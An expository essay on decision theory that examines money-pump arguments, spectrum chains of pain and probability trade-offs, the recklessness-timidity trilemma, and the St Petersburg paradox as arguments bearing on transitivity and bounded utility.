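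Whether the tenant accepts the 101st swap depends on how much each improvement is worth to them. If winning on one more criterion is worth 0.5 units of needed money, they refuse, because the swap costs a whole unit. The exploiter can then lower the fee to 0.4 units and continue. If the improvement is worth 1.5 units, the tenant accepts at the original price. After the 102nd swap they are back in flat A, two units short of what they need, and every further round costs them three more.

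An exploiter who knows the size of the surplus doesn't have to wait for it to run out. In the Upfront Money Pump, the exploiter can start by charging 101 units to keep flat A. A tenant who values each improvement at 1.5 units sees this as a loss of one unit, and would rather accept that than end up in B. If each improvement is worth only 0.5 units, a fee of 100.4 also works. The surplus determines how much the exploiter must charge before the tenant is worse off.

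It is also hard to be sure that surplus money has no value. Suppose there is a 1% chance that illness will raise the tenant's needs from 900 to 1,000. Each surplus unit then has an expected value of 0.01 units of needed money, so the first 99 swaps cost the tenant 0.99 of those units in expectation. The objection holds only for people who are certain they will never need the money and have nobody to give it to.

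A stricter tenant might refuse to spend any of the money they need on a nicer flat. Buffon gave necessary income this kind of priority over luxuries. Such a tenant pays only from surplus money and loses nothing of value by doing so, which means that no literal money pump can hurt them.

### Paying in warmth instead of money

The exploiter can take something other than money from this stricter tenant. Gustafsson defines A− as an option just like A except that it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about, which need not be money. Suppose the landlord first offers to let the tenant stay in flat A with the heating turned down by half a degree. If A is still warmer than B, it is still better on warmth and quiet, so the tenant prefers the cooler A to B. They also prefer A at its original temperature to the cooler A. These are the two preferences the pump requires. The tenant reasons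 backwards as before and accepts the cooler flat, although they could have kept the warmer one.

Someone with few needs might reply that all three flats are warm enough, so half a degree makes no difference to them. Without warmth, A and B tie, because A is quieter and B has more light. B and C also tie, because each wins on one of the two. C still beats A on both. The strict preferences no longer form a circle, so the original pump no longer works.

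Transitivity still fails, because the tenant finds A as good as B and B as good as C, yet prefers C to A. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump doesn't cover cases like this, so it doesn't show that rational preferences must be fully transitive. The defender of finite needs has a point here, because more comparisons end in ties once some needs are met, and the classic argument doesn't work against ties.

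An exploiter may still be able to profit from ties. If the tenant values money, the exploiter can pay them 0.1 units to move from C to B and another 0.1 to move from B to A, since a small payment is enough to break a tie. The exploiter then charges one unit for the move back to C, which leaves the tenant where they started with 0.8 units less. This fails if the tenant has more money than they need, because the payments then give them no reason to move.

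In 2010 Gustafsson proposed a method that needs no such payments. The exploiter offers three gambles on the roll of a die:

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | B | A |
| Second | B | A | C |
| Third | A | C | B |

The second gamble is better than the first if the die shows 5 or 6, because it gives C instead of A, and the two tie on every other roll. By dominance, the tenant should prefer the second. By the same reasoning, the third is better than the second and the first is better than the third, so the ties between flats lead to a circle of strict preferences between gambles.

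Mongin accepts that this method is valid but thinks its scope is limited, because preferences can depend on which event occurs. In one of his examples, a climber chooses which of three mountains to climb in a year's time. If the climber is in excellent shape by then, all three climbs will be equally dull, and if in mediocre shape, equally horrendous. The climber will have a preference only if in fair shape, so gambles on the climber's condition produce no circle. Needs that may or may not be met by the time of the choice could have the same effect. But if the tenant's preferences between the flats don't depend on anything uncertain, the die creates the circle and the exploiter can use it.

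### When money never loses its value

Bounded utility protects an agent from the pump even less than satiation does. Suppose w units of money have utility w/(w + 10), which is always below 1, and each swap to a preferred flat adds 0.001. For a tenant with 1,000 units, paying one unit lowers utility by about 0.00001, a hundredth of the gain from the swap. The payment is a real loss, but the tenant still accepts it, so the pump works from the start.

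Each unit matters more to the tenant as they get poorer. After 303 rounds they are back in flat A with 91 units. They swap once more, to C, which leaves them with 90 units. The value of their money has now fallen from 0.990 to 0.900. They refuse to pay a whole unit for the next swap, because that would lower the value by about another 0.00101. The exploiter can continue by charging less.

A ceiling does limit the total loss. However rich the tenant was at first, losing everything reduces the value of their money by less than 1. If the value of money were the square root of the amount instead, the possible loss would grow without limit as the tenant's initial wealth increased. But Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss, since any payment for something one could have kept for free is enough.

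The size of the loss matters only for a version of the pump that ruins the agent. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show how to take a million dollars from an agent that will pay one more cent for a preferred option however much it has already paid. The tenant doesn't meet this condition, because they eventually refuse to pay another unit. Neither does an agent with logarithmic utility, even though that utility has no upper bound. Diminishing value can therefore protect an agent from ruin, whether or not its utility is bounded, but the agent can still lose money to the pump.

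The total loss can also stay small if the agent sets the price. Jones could pay $1 in the first round, $0.50 in the second, $0.25 in the third, and so on, and never lose as much as $2. Dougherty therefore has the seller hold Jones to her original price. Even with shrinking payments, she would still be paying for ice cream she already had.

### When no price is low enough

A contented person might instead deny that A− is better than B, however small the payment, and so reject Gustafsson's principle that someone who strictly prefers one option to another will still prefer it at a small enough cost.

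The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* defends a version of this position. It argues that there may be a limit to how little a payment can be worth. An agent might prefer A to B by less than the smallest coin is worth, and then the trading stops.

The exploiter can respond by charging a chance of having to pay instead of a fixed price. If A is worth a tenth of a cent more to the agent than B, the agent will refuse to pay one cent to trade B for A, but should accept a 1-in-20 chance of having to pay it, which costs a twentieth of a cent on average. Gustafsson suggests such a lottery for agents who care only about things that come in whole units. According to the post, arbitrarily small probabilities need not exist either. An exploiter has to generate the chance physically, and nobody could toss enough coins to produce a probability of one divided by Graham's number, an integer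 with far too many digits to write down.

This may be right as a point about physics, but it protects very few preferences. Any particular sequence of a hundred fair coin tosses has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰. To escape an exploiter who charges a dollar with that probability, an agent must prefer A to B by less than a dollar divided by 10³⁰. Gustafsson's principle also concerns what is possible, whether or not anyone could build it. The post concludes that its agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between A, B and C. One commenter notes that the agent still differs in taking A over B every time it has a free choice, and that it would go round the circle any number of times at no cost.

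A contented person could also escape the lottery by ranking options lexicographically. They would compare options first by everything they might have to give up, and use their preference between A and B only to break ties. They would then accept no chance of a loss, however small, to get A. Like any such lexicographic ranking, this violates continuity. The post *Money pumping* explicitly links transitivity to immunity from exploitation only for agents whose preferences are complete and continuous.

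Such a ranking is coherent, and the money pump does not work against someone who has it. But the circular preferences would then have almost no effect on what the person does. Such a tenant would not climb one extra stair or wait one extra minute to get A instead of B. Few people's preferences between homes, meals or jobs are this weak, and having modest needs is no reason for them to be.

Slote's moderate people, who sometimes turn down what they admit is better, would escape the pump differently. A moderate tenant who finds all three flats satisfactory can refuse every offer and stay in A. This tenant violates the premise that agents choose by their preferences, so the escape doesn't depend on how they value money. People can also escape by resolving in advance to refuse all offers and then keeping to that plan. Rabinowicz accepts that this works, but argues that rationality doesn't require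 anyone to keep to such a plan.

### Whether the argument needs a payment at all

A common reply to worries about money is that money only illustrates the fault in circular preferences. Gustafsson gave the most radical version of this reply in 2013. Levy (2014) recounts and criticises the argument in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. If someone with circular preferences must choose once between A, B and C, they will prefer one of the others whatever they choose. There are no trades or fees, so it makes no difference whether the person has enough money.

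Levy objects that preferences between pairs need not determine what is best among three. He uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice goes mountaineering rather than stay at home because staying would seem cowardly. Offered all three, he can happily go to Rome, where he will seem cultured. Gustafsson would include the cowardice in the description of the outcome, which may remove the circle. But Levy argues that even when the outcomes can't be redescribed in this way, a person may compare three options by a different standard than they use for two.

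The tenant's three flats, for example, are each best on one criterion, second on another and worst on the third. When all three are on offer, it seems reasonable to call them equally good and take any of them. Anyone who insists this is a bad choice because the tenant prefers another flat in a pairwise comparison is assuming what the argument was meant to prove.

The original pump avoids this difficulty because it compares A with A−. A− is a cooler version of flat A, identical in every other respect, and the tenant agrees that it is worse. No theory of how to choose among three flats justifies accepting the cooler one when the tenant could have the warmer one without giving anything up. The argument therefore requires the agent to lose something, but it can be anything the agent cares about.

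### The verdict on each kind of agent

An agent with bounded utility can have both of the preferences that the pump requires. If more money is always worth more to the agent, it prefers A to A−, and if the payment is small enough, it prefers A− to B. Other kinds of contented agent lack at least one of these preferences, and which they lack depends on the kind.

| Agent with circular preferences | Is the payment a loss? | Does the pump work? |
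|---|---|---|
| Value of money is bounded but always rising | Yes | Yes, though the total loss has a limit |
| Value of money is flat past a threshold | Only once the surplus is gone | Yes, if the fee exceeds the surplus by a small enough amount |
| The same, but never spends needed money on lesser wants | Not if it comes from the surplus | Only with a cost in something else the agent wants |
| No cost is small enough to be worth paying | Yes | No, because the agent won't pay |
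| Settles for what is good enough | Yes | No, because the agent can refuse every offer |

The table omits an agent with every need met and no further wants, because it would be indifferent between A, B and C and so have no circular preferences to exploit. The last two agents escape the money pump without relying on a ceiling. Someone who wanted unlimited wealth could also refuse to pay anything for A over B, or decide to keep what they have.

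## Chains of small trade-offs: where a bound protects transitivity

The money pump is an argument for transitivity. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued against transitivity with long chains of outcomes in which every step is a change for the worse, yet the last outcome is better than the first. Their claim is about which outcomes are better, all things considered, and not just about what people prefer. A ceiling on utility offers a way to keep transitivity and explain where such a chain breaks.

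### A year of agony and a very long ache

In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson quotes an example from Rachels with 26 outcomes, each a period of pain in one person's life. Outcome A is a year of excruciating agony. B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, C is 10,000 years of slightly milder pain, and so on. The last outcome, Z, is 10⁵⁰ years of very mild pain. Rachels judges each outcome worse than the one before it, but Z better than A. Temkin's version starts with two years of torture, doubles the duration at each step, and ends with a sore hangnail that lasts thousands of years.

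The argument rests on three claims:

- Trade-offs: any pain is less bad than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
- Spectrum: pains range from agony to very mild discomfort through a series of distinguishable intensities.
- Priority: very mild discomfort, however long it lasts, is less bad than a significant period of agony.

If "worse than" is transitive, the trade-offs claim seems to make Z worse than A, which the priority claim denies. Temkin thinks there are strong reasons both to accept transitivity and to reject it, and he doesn't conclude that it is false (Pummer 2017, *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*).

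### A chain that never reaches the mild pain

Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, reply that preferences can satisfy these assumptions and still be transitive. They compare the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles chases a tortoise with a head start. Each time he reaches the place where the tortoise was, it has moved on a little, so Zeno concluded that Achilles never catches it. But the stages get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them take a finite time. In the same way, infinitely many small falls in intensity can add up to a limited fall, so the chain may never get down to mild discomfort.

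A formula with an upper bound shows how this can happen. Suppose a pain of intensity i lasting t years has badness i × t/(t + 10). Extra years always make the pain worse, but its badness never reaches i. Let the intensities of Rachels's 26 pains run from 26 down to 1.

| Outcome | Intensity | Years | Badness | Worse than the previous outcome? | Worse than A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 1 | 2.36 | | |
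| B | 25 | 100 | 22.73 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 24 | 10,000 | 23.98 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 23 | 1 million | 23.00 | No | Yes |
| E | 22 | 100 million | 22.00 | No | Yes |
| … | | | | No | Yes |
| X | 3 | 10⁴⁶ | 3.00 | No | Yes |
| Y | 2 | 10⁴⁸ | 2.00 | No | No |
| Z | 1 | 10⁵⁰ | 1.00 | No | No |

The chain breaks between C and D. C has a badness of 23.98, and a pain of intensity 23 never gets that bad, however long it lasts. After that, each outcome is less bad than the one before it. Z is less bad than A, as Rachels thinks it should be. The ranking is transitive because each outcome has a single number.

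If we lengthened the pain less at each step, we could get further down the scale before a step failed. For example, 38 years at intensity 3 would be slightly worse than A, but no length of time at intensity 2 would be worse than A. We could also make the steps smaller and go from 3 to 2.5, then 2.4, then 2.37. With well-chosen durations, each pain would be worse than the last. There would always be a next step, because the badness of any pain is below its intensity, which leaves room for a slightly milder pain that is worse because it lasts longer. But every intensity in the chain would have to stay above 2.36, so the chain would never reach very mild discomfort.

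The ceiling has to be low enough to do this. If we replace the 10 in the formula with 100, a year of agony has a badness of only 0.26, and 10⁵⁰ years at intensity 1 are worse. Transitivity still holds, but the priority claim fails. Anyone who accepts both, and measures badness with numbers, has to say that the badness of mild discomfort stays below some limit however long it lasts, but can still let the badness of agony grow without limit.

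In *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, Broome (2025) finds the same mistake in the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument about populations. Parfit supposed that for any population with good lives, some much larger population with slightly less good lives would be better. He inferred that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a large one with excellent lives. Broome points out that quality of life could fall at every step and still level off well above "barely worth living". He adds that this doesn't require each extra person to have less value than the last, since the ranking of populations leaves us some choice about the numerical scale.

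### Whether one size of step works throughout

Carlson thinks the Zeno reply exposes only a technical flaw. The trade-offs claim can mean that for each pain there is some small fall in intensity that a longer duration would outweigh. The size of the fall may then differ from pain to pain, which lets the steps shrink. But the claim can also mean that there is one small fall, the same size for every pain, that a longer duration would always outweigh. On this reading the argument is valid, because equal steps lead from agony to mild discomfort in a finite number of moves. Carlson finds the two readings equally plausible. He also doubts that people can tell infinitely many intensities apart, and if they can't, the steps cannot go on shrinking forever.

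The formula with a ceiling satisfies the trade-offs claim when the steps can shrink but not when they must be equal. So a defender of the ceiling has to say that, at some point in the chain, a slightly milder pain is better no matter how much longer it lasts. Pummer finds this very implausible. He argues that making a pain vastly longer would make it vastly worse, however long it already lasts.

He supports this with a case he credits to Caspar Hare. You would rather eat a candy bar and then die than die immediately. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads you die immediately, and on tails you suffer mild pain for n years and then die. You could instead choose a toss that gives you the candy bar before you die on heads but makes the pain last many times longer on tails. The candy bar hardly seems worth the longer pain, but an agent who follows the formula can prefer this second toss.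 If n is 10,000 and the pain has an intensity of 1, its badness is already 0.999 and no extension can add more than 0.001, so the agent takes a candy bar worth 0.002 even if the pain will then last 10⁵⁰ years.

The case counts against a ceiling on the badness of pain, but the imagined person suffers for far longer than anyone has lived. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, doubts that self-interest covers so long a period. If a person's memories, values and tastes change at the normal rate, someone alive in 10,000 years may have so little in common with them that it is unclear whether the later pain is theirs. On this view, a chain should fit into roughly one lifetime.

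Temkin suggested that seven small steps might lead from torture to a mosquito bite, just as seven two-inch steps lead from a very short man of 5 feet 2 inches to a very tall one of 6 feet 4 inches. Doubling the duration each time would turn one year of torture into 128 years of mosquito bites. Voorhoeve replies that Temkin gives no reason to think pain is like height in this respect. If seven steps covered the whole range, each would be a large drop in intensity, and it would be much less obvious that the longer pain is always worse. Temkin also asked whether anyone would choose a pain of −596 for four years over one of −597 for two. Almost nobody would, but if we continued in steps of that size, the pain of −1 at the end would last 2⁵⁹⁷ years.

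Giving up transitivity may not solve the problem either. Pummer compares each pain directly with two years of torture instead of with the pain before it. A long enough period of torture is worse than two years of it. Suppose also that whenever enough of one pain is worse than the two years, enough of a slightly milder pain is worse too. Then some number of years with a sore hangnail is worse than two years of torture. This argument doesn't assume transitivity, so rejecting transitivity would not be enough to avoid its conclusion. Pummer argues that anyone drawn to the trade-offs claim should also accept the supposition about slightly milder pains, because both say that enough extra duration makes up for a slight fall in intensity. He concludes that the spectrum argument is at best a weak reason to reject transitivity.

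A limit on how badly off one person can be doesn't block chains of trade-offs between different people. In one of Temkin's examples, we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, or a larger number of people of a slightly less serious condition, and so on down to a vast number of headaches. If each headache has a small, fixed badness, enough of them add up to more than a death. A limit stops this only if it applies to the total. Voorhoeve suggests a different rule, under which a person's claim to help counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Headaches then count when the alternative is another minor ailment, but not when someone's life is at stake. He keeps transitivity by treating "curing headaches when a life is at stake" and "curing headaches when none is" as different outcomes.

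### Why each step looks acceptable

Psychology offers an explanation of how people can accept every step of a chain but reject the result. *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) discusses a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Alice wears a device that gives her a constant electric current, controlled by a dial numbered from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she can turn the dial up one notch and collect $10,000, but she can never turn it down. Quinn supposed that she cannot feel the difference between neighbouring notches, yet would return all the money to escape the pain at notch 1,000.

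Voorhoeve and Binmore answer that if no notch felt different from its neighbour on the way up, notch 1,000 would feel like notch 0, so at least one step must change Alice's chances of being in pain. In a revised version of the case, she notices slight differences but thinks each is too small to matter next to $10,000. They describe this as similarity-based choice: when two options are alike in one respect and clearly different in another, people tend to ignore the respect in which they are alike. Alice therefore ignores the difference in pain between neighbouring notches, but the difference between notch 0 and notch 1,000 is too large to ignore, and it determines her choice.

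They propose that Alice compare each notch with notch 0 by asking how much money would make her indifferent between the two. Suppose she would need $60,000 to stay at notch 0 instead of moving to notch 11, but would pay up to $50,000 to avoid moving to notch 749. Notch 11 is then better than notch 749. This gives every notch a number, so the resulting preferences are transitive.

The same habit could explain our judgements about the pain chains, where neighbouring pains differ slightly in intensity and greatly in duration. But it doesn't show which judgement is wrong. Voorhoeve claims only that we have reason to distrust at least one, whether a judgement about neighbours or the comparison between the two ends.

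### The devil's offers

Probability can take the place of intensity in these chains. In a case that Beckstead and Thomas call Devil at Your Deathbed, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. Each later offer again multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and dies shortly afterwards.

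Each trade looks attractive, since it offers ten times as much life for a 0.1% reduction in the chance of getting it. Kosonen points out in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that the person could have stopped at ten billion years with a probability above 0.99. That would have taken ten trades. After 693 trades, the chance of getting anything has fallen below one half.

The case has a forerunner in the Lifespan Dilemma, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky devised from an argument by Wei Dai. In the version in *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, an agent will probably live for a number of years written as a one followed by ten billion zeros. It can exchange this for a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of an unimaginably longer life. The exchange looks terrible, but a long series of smaller exchanges can have the same result, each adding vastly more life for a tiny extra risk of death. If each one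 cut the chance of survival by 0.1%, it would take about 2.3 million exchanges to go from near certainty to one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. *Lifespan Dilemma* concludes that an agent who rejects the original exchange apparently has to give up maximising expected utility or have a bounded utility function.

### Why one of three results is unavoidable

Beckstead and Thomas turn the case into a proof about any theory that ranks prospects. The theory must have at least one of three properties, stated here for a given kind of good, such as years of life or lives saved:

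- Recklessness: for any finite payoff x, however good, and any positive probability p, however small, there is a finite payoff y such that a chance p of y is better than x for certain.
- Timidity: for any percentage s above zero, however small, there are a finite payoff x and a positive probability p such that a chance p of x is no worse than any other finite payoff with a probability s percent lower.
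- Non-transitivity: for some prospects A, B and C, the theory ranks A above B and B above C, but does not rank A above C.

To prove this, suppose that a theory is not timid. Then there is some percentage cut in probability that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for, whatever the current payoff and probability. Say this cut is 0.1%. Starting from any guaranteed payoff x, we can find a better prospect with probability 0.999, then a better one still with probability 0.999², and so on. After n steps the probability is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below any positive p if n is large enough.

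If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect in this series is better than getting x for certain. Its chance of paying off may be lower than p, but raising that chance to p makes the prospect better still. So a chance p of some finite payoff is better than getting x for certain. Since this holds for any x and p, the theory is reckless. The same proof works for any other fixed cut.

The Zeno reply is also unavailable here, because every cut is the same size. If the cuts shrank, so that the devil took away 1/4 of the probability, then 1/9 of what remained, then 1/16 and so on, the probability would never fall below one half. An agent that would accept some small enough cut at each stage, but no single size of cut at every stage, is timid by the definition above. A chain of probabilities is also easier to assess than a chain of pain intensities, because we know exactly what it means for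 a probability to fall by 0.1%, and Beckstead and Thomas see no natural boundary between high and low probabilities.

### How a ceiling stops the trades

Under expected utility, preferences are always transitive, so an agent must be reckless or timid. An unbounded utility function makes it reckless, since for any small probability there is a prize with enough utility to make up for it. The corresponding proof for timidity is short. Let nothing have a utility of 0, and suppose that utility has a least ceiling M. For any cut s, written as a fraction, some finite payoff x has a utility of at least (1 − s)M. For any other payoff y, u(y) is at most M, so

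(1 − s) × p × u(y) ≤ (1 − s) × p × M ≤ p × u(x)

No payoff can make up for the cut, so the agent is timid by definition. If utility has no upper bound, there is always a y with u(y) greater than u(x)/(1 − s), so a large enough payoff makes up for any cut that leaves some probability. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore timid exactly when its utility is bounded above.

The table applies this to the devil's first five offers. One agent's utility for x years is x/(x + 10), which stays below 1. The other's is log₁₀(1 + x), which has no upper limit.

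| Trades made | Years | Probability | Expected utility, bounded | Expected utility, unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0909 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9990 | 0.4995 | 1.040 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9980 | 0.9073 | 2.000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.9871 | 2.991 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9960 | 0.9950 | 3.984 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.9949 | 4.975 |

The bounded agent makes four trades and refuses the fifth. It would refuse even if the devil offered more than 100,000 years, because 10,000 years already have over 99.9% of the greatest possible utility. The devil could still tempt it with smaller cuts in probability, but every deal it accepts must be worth more than the sure year, which has a utility of 1/11. Since every prize has a utility below 1, the agent's chance of survival stays above 1 in 11, however many trades it makes.

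The unbounded agent also stops, after about a thousand trades, because multiplying the years by 10 then raises its utility by less than 0.1%. But the devil can persuade it to continue by multiplying the years by 100 instead. Some larger prize would always persuade it to go on, which is enough to make it reckless. If its utility were the number of years, it would accept every tenfold offer, since each one multiplies the expected years by 9.99.

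Someone might be timid about years of their own life and reckless about other goods. Beckstead and Thomas mention boredom as a possible reason to think extra years eventually have almost no value, though they are sceptical. In any case, boredom gives no reason to care less about the thousandth person saved than about the first.

A matching trilemma applies to bad outcomes. A negatively reckless agent would rather suffer for 1,000 years for certain than face a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for some much longer time. An agent that maximizes expected utility is reckless in this way when its utility has no lower bound. An agent that counts only unmet needs can therefore be timid about benefits and reckless about harms.

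### Following the chain in either direction

The proof shows that if "better than" is transitive and each of the devil's trades is an improvement, then a tiny chance of an enormous life is better than a sure year. Someone who is sure that the year is better can keep transitivity by concluding that at least one of the trades was a mistake, but someone who is also sure that every trade is an improvement has to reject transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their argument could count in favour of rejecting it, though they are not inclined to do so themselves.

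Rejecting transitivity would help less than it seems to, for the reason Pummer gives about pain. We can compare each of the devil's deals directly with the sure year. If one deal is better than the sure year, then a deal offering ten times as many years with a 0.1% lower probability seems better than the sure year too. Applying this inference 50,000 times makes the last deal better than the sure year without assuming transitivity. An agent with bounded utility has to reject the inference at some point. The agent in the table refuses the fifth trade but ranks every deal above the sure year until the 2,397th.

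There are reasons to distrust both intuitions, so they don't settle the matter. People who choose by similarity may overlook a 0.1% cut in probability next to a tenfold gain, which would make refusing a trade seem less reasonable than it is. But nobody has a clear sense of how 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years compares with one year, so the last deal may seem worse than it is. The proof shows that anyone who keeps transitivity must choose between timidity and recklessness, but it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

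## The St Petersburg game as a case for a ceiling on utility

The best-known argument for timidity over recklessness is a coin-tossing game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. A prize of $2ⁿ has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so every possible result adds exactly $1 to the expected prize:

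½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit, although every prize is finite. An agent whose utility is the number of dollars it has should therefore give everything it owns for one ticket. But the player has a 3-in-4 chance of winning no more than $4. The philosopher Ian Hacking guessed that few people would pay even $25. Anyone who did would have a 15-in-16 chance of losing money.

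Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713, using a die. Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. The game takes its name from the St Petersburg journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel discussed it in 1738.

### Cramer's threshold and Bernoulli's curve

Cramer's first answer was that beyond some amount, more money adds no pleasure. In a letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he wrote that the infinite sum comes from the enormous prizes that follow very long runs of tails, and that such a prize would please him no more than 10 or 20 million coins. For his calculation he treated all sums above 2²⁴ coins, about 16.8 million, as equal in value.

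The prizes in Cramer's version were 1, 2, 4 and so on. The first 25 prizes, from 1 to 2²⁴, each add half a coin to the expected value, for a total of 12.5. All the later results together have a probability of 1/2²⁵ and count as 2²⁴ coins, the ceiling, so they add another half. The game is therefore worth 13 coins. The exact ceiling hardly matters, because doubling it adds only half a coin. With a ceiling of about a trillion coins, the game would be worth 21.

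Cramer knew that a threshold would be controversial, so he also offered a curve on which more money is always better. If utility is the square root of the prize, the game is worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli used the logarithm instead. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) gives the calculation for prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a player with no other money:

½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ⅛ ln 8 + … = 2 ln 2 = ln 4

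The player values the game as much as a sure $4. Bernoulli himself applied the logarithm to the player's total wealth, which makes richer people willing to pay more. Someone with $1,000 should pay up to about $11, and a millionaire up to about $21.

Both curves are unbounded, so people's refusal to pay much for the original game is no evidence of a ceiling.

### Menger's faster prizes

The case for a ceiling comes from a version of the game that the mathematician Karl Menger published in 1934. If utility grows more slowly than money but has no ceiling, the prizes can grow fast enough to make up for it. For example, if utility is the natural logarithm of money, a prize of e raised to the power 2ⁿ has a utility of 2ⁿ, so the game's expected utility is still infinite.

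| First head on toss | Probability | Prize | Logarithm of the prize | Probability × logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $7.39 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $54.60 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $2,981 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $8.9 million | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $79 trillion | 32 | 1 |

The last column again adds up to infinity. The same method works for any utility function without an upper limit, because for every n there is some prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. If utility always stays below some number M, no such list of prizes exists, and the expected utility of any game is also below M.

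The next table shows the sure sum that different agents would value as much as each game. All of them start with no money.

| Utility of x dollars | Prizes $2, $4, $8, … | Prizes $7.39, $54.60, $2,981, … |
|---|---|---|
| x | No sum is enough | No sum is enough |
| √x | $5.83 | No sum is enough |
| log x | $4 | No sum is enough |
| x up to 2²⁴, then flat | $25 | $1.6 million |
| x/(x + 10) | $4.31 | $20.61 |

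The last two agents have bounded utility, so they put a finite value on both games. But a ceiling alone doesn't guarantee that this value is modest. The agent with Cramer's threshold would give up a sure $1.5 million for Menger's kind of game, despite a 7-in-8 chance of winning less than $3,000. The last agent values the same game at about $21 because a few thousand dollars already brings its utility close to the ceiling.

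### Arrow, Aumann and a long and happy life

The economist Kenneth Arrow restated Menger's argument in 1951, and in 1970 he concluded that a rational agent's utility function should be bounded, because only a bound avoids the paradox. He also derived a bound from axioms of preference, but the derivation works only if the axioms cover games like the St Petersburg game.

Aumann (1977), in *The St. Petersburg paradox*, extended the argument beyond money to include prizes that nobody could buy. His examples include entering a monastery, climbing a mountain and doing research that might have spectacular results.

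Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises another of Aumann's arguments, which doesn't involve an infinite game. An agent with unbounded utility would give up a long and happy life for a one-in-a-million chance of some better outcome, with immediate death otherwise. Aumann found this very unreasonable.

His judgement implies a ceiling on utility, and we can calculate how high it could be. Let immediate death have a utility of 0 and a long and happy life a utility of 1. If an agent would refuse to stake such a life on a one-in-a-million chance of any outcome, however good, then no outcome has a utility above a million. On this scale, a life could be hundreds of thousands of times as good as a long and happy one. The agent could still stake its life on a one-in-a-thousand chance of an outcome with a utility of 2,000.

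Lehmann accepts Aumann's argument against unbounded utility but points out that it doesn't exclude infinite utility. Suppose a long and happy life is infinitely better than death or any sum of money, and nothing is better than such a life. Someone with these preferences would never risk that life for a small chance of something else. But if they had only weeks to live, they would choose an operation that offered any chance of a long and happy life, however likely it was to kill them at once. Lehmann thinks this needn't be irrational, although it violates continuity. His proposal allows infinite utility but keeps a best outcome, so it does little to defend wanting more without limit.

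### Finite banks and limited time

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St Petersburg game because anyone who offers it is pretending to have unlimited funds. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, calculates that if no prize can exceed about a billion dollars, the expected prize in the version that starts at $1 falls from infinity to about $15. A player whose utility was the number of dollars would then have good reason to pay little.

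Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that the player only needs to think there is some chance the bank can pay. A one-in-a-billion chance of playing the full game still has an infinite expected prize. A central bank could also promise to print whatever it owed. Jeffrey answered that inflation would make the largest prizes less valuable, but the game could offer something other than money, such as days in heaven.

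Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue that money and everything it can buy exist only in finite amounts, so the usefulness of any real prize is finite and utility functions need no bound. This may be a good reason not to worry about the game in practice, but it doesn't change the agent's preferences. An agent with unbounded utility would still stake a long and happy life on a tiny chance of a large enough prize if it came to believe such a prize was possible.

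The economist Paul Samuelson observed that nobody would sell a ticket, because the seller would face an infinite expected loss. This explains why the game never takes place, but not how much a ticket would be worth to a player.

Limited time to toss the coin is a weaker objection than limited time to enjoy the prize, because one throw of a dart at a line from 0 to 1 can replace all the tosses. The first half of the line wins $2, the next quarter wins $4, the next eighth wins $8, and so on. Someone with forty years left can spend only a limited amount, which is a reason to think that money has a ceiling on its utility for that person. This gives no reason for a ceiling if the prize is more years of life or benefits to other people.

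### Growth over time

Peters rejects the expected prize as a guide to action because it averages over everything that might happen, while a person lives through only one series of events. Peters and Gell-Mann illustrate the difference with a bet that increases a player's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A player who starts with $1 has an expected wealth of about $131 after 100 rounds, but would have about half a cent after 50 heads and 50 tails.

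Peters therefore proposes to judge a gamble by how fast wealth would grow if the player took it repeatedly. Suppose a player with wealth w pays c for a ticket and wins x. Their wealth is multiplied by (w − c + x)/w, and over many rounds the growth rate approaches the average logarithm of this factor. An agent with logarithmic utility maximises the same quantity. Peters can thus explain why people should pay little for the original game without assuming anything about how much they enjoy money.

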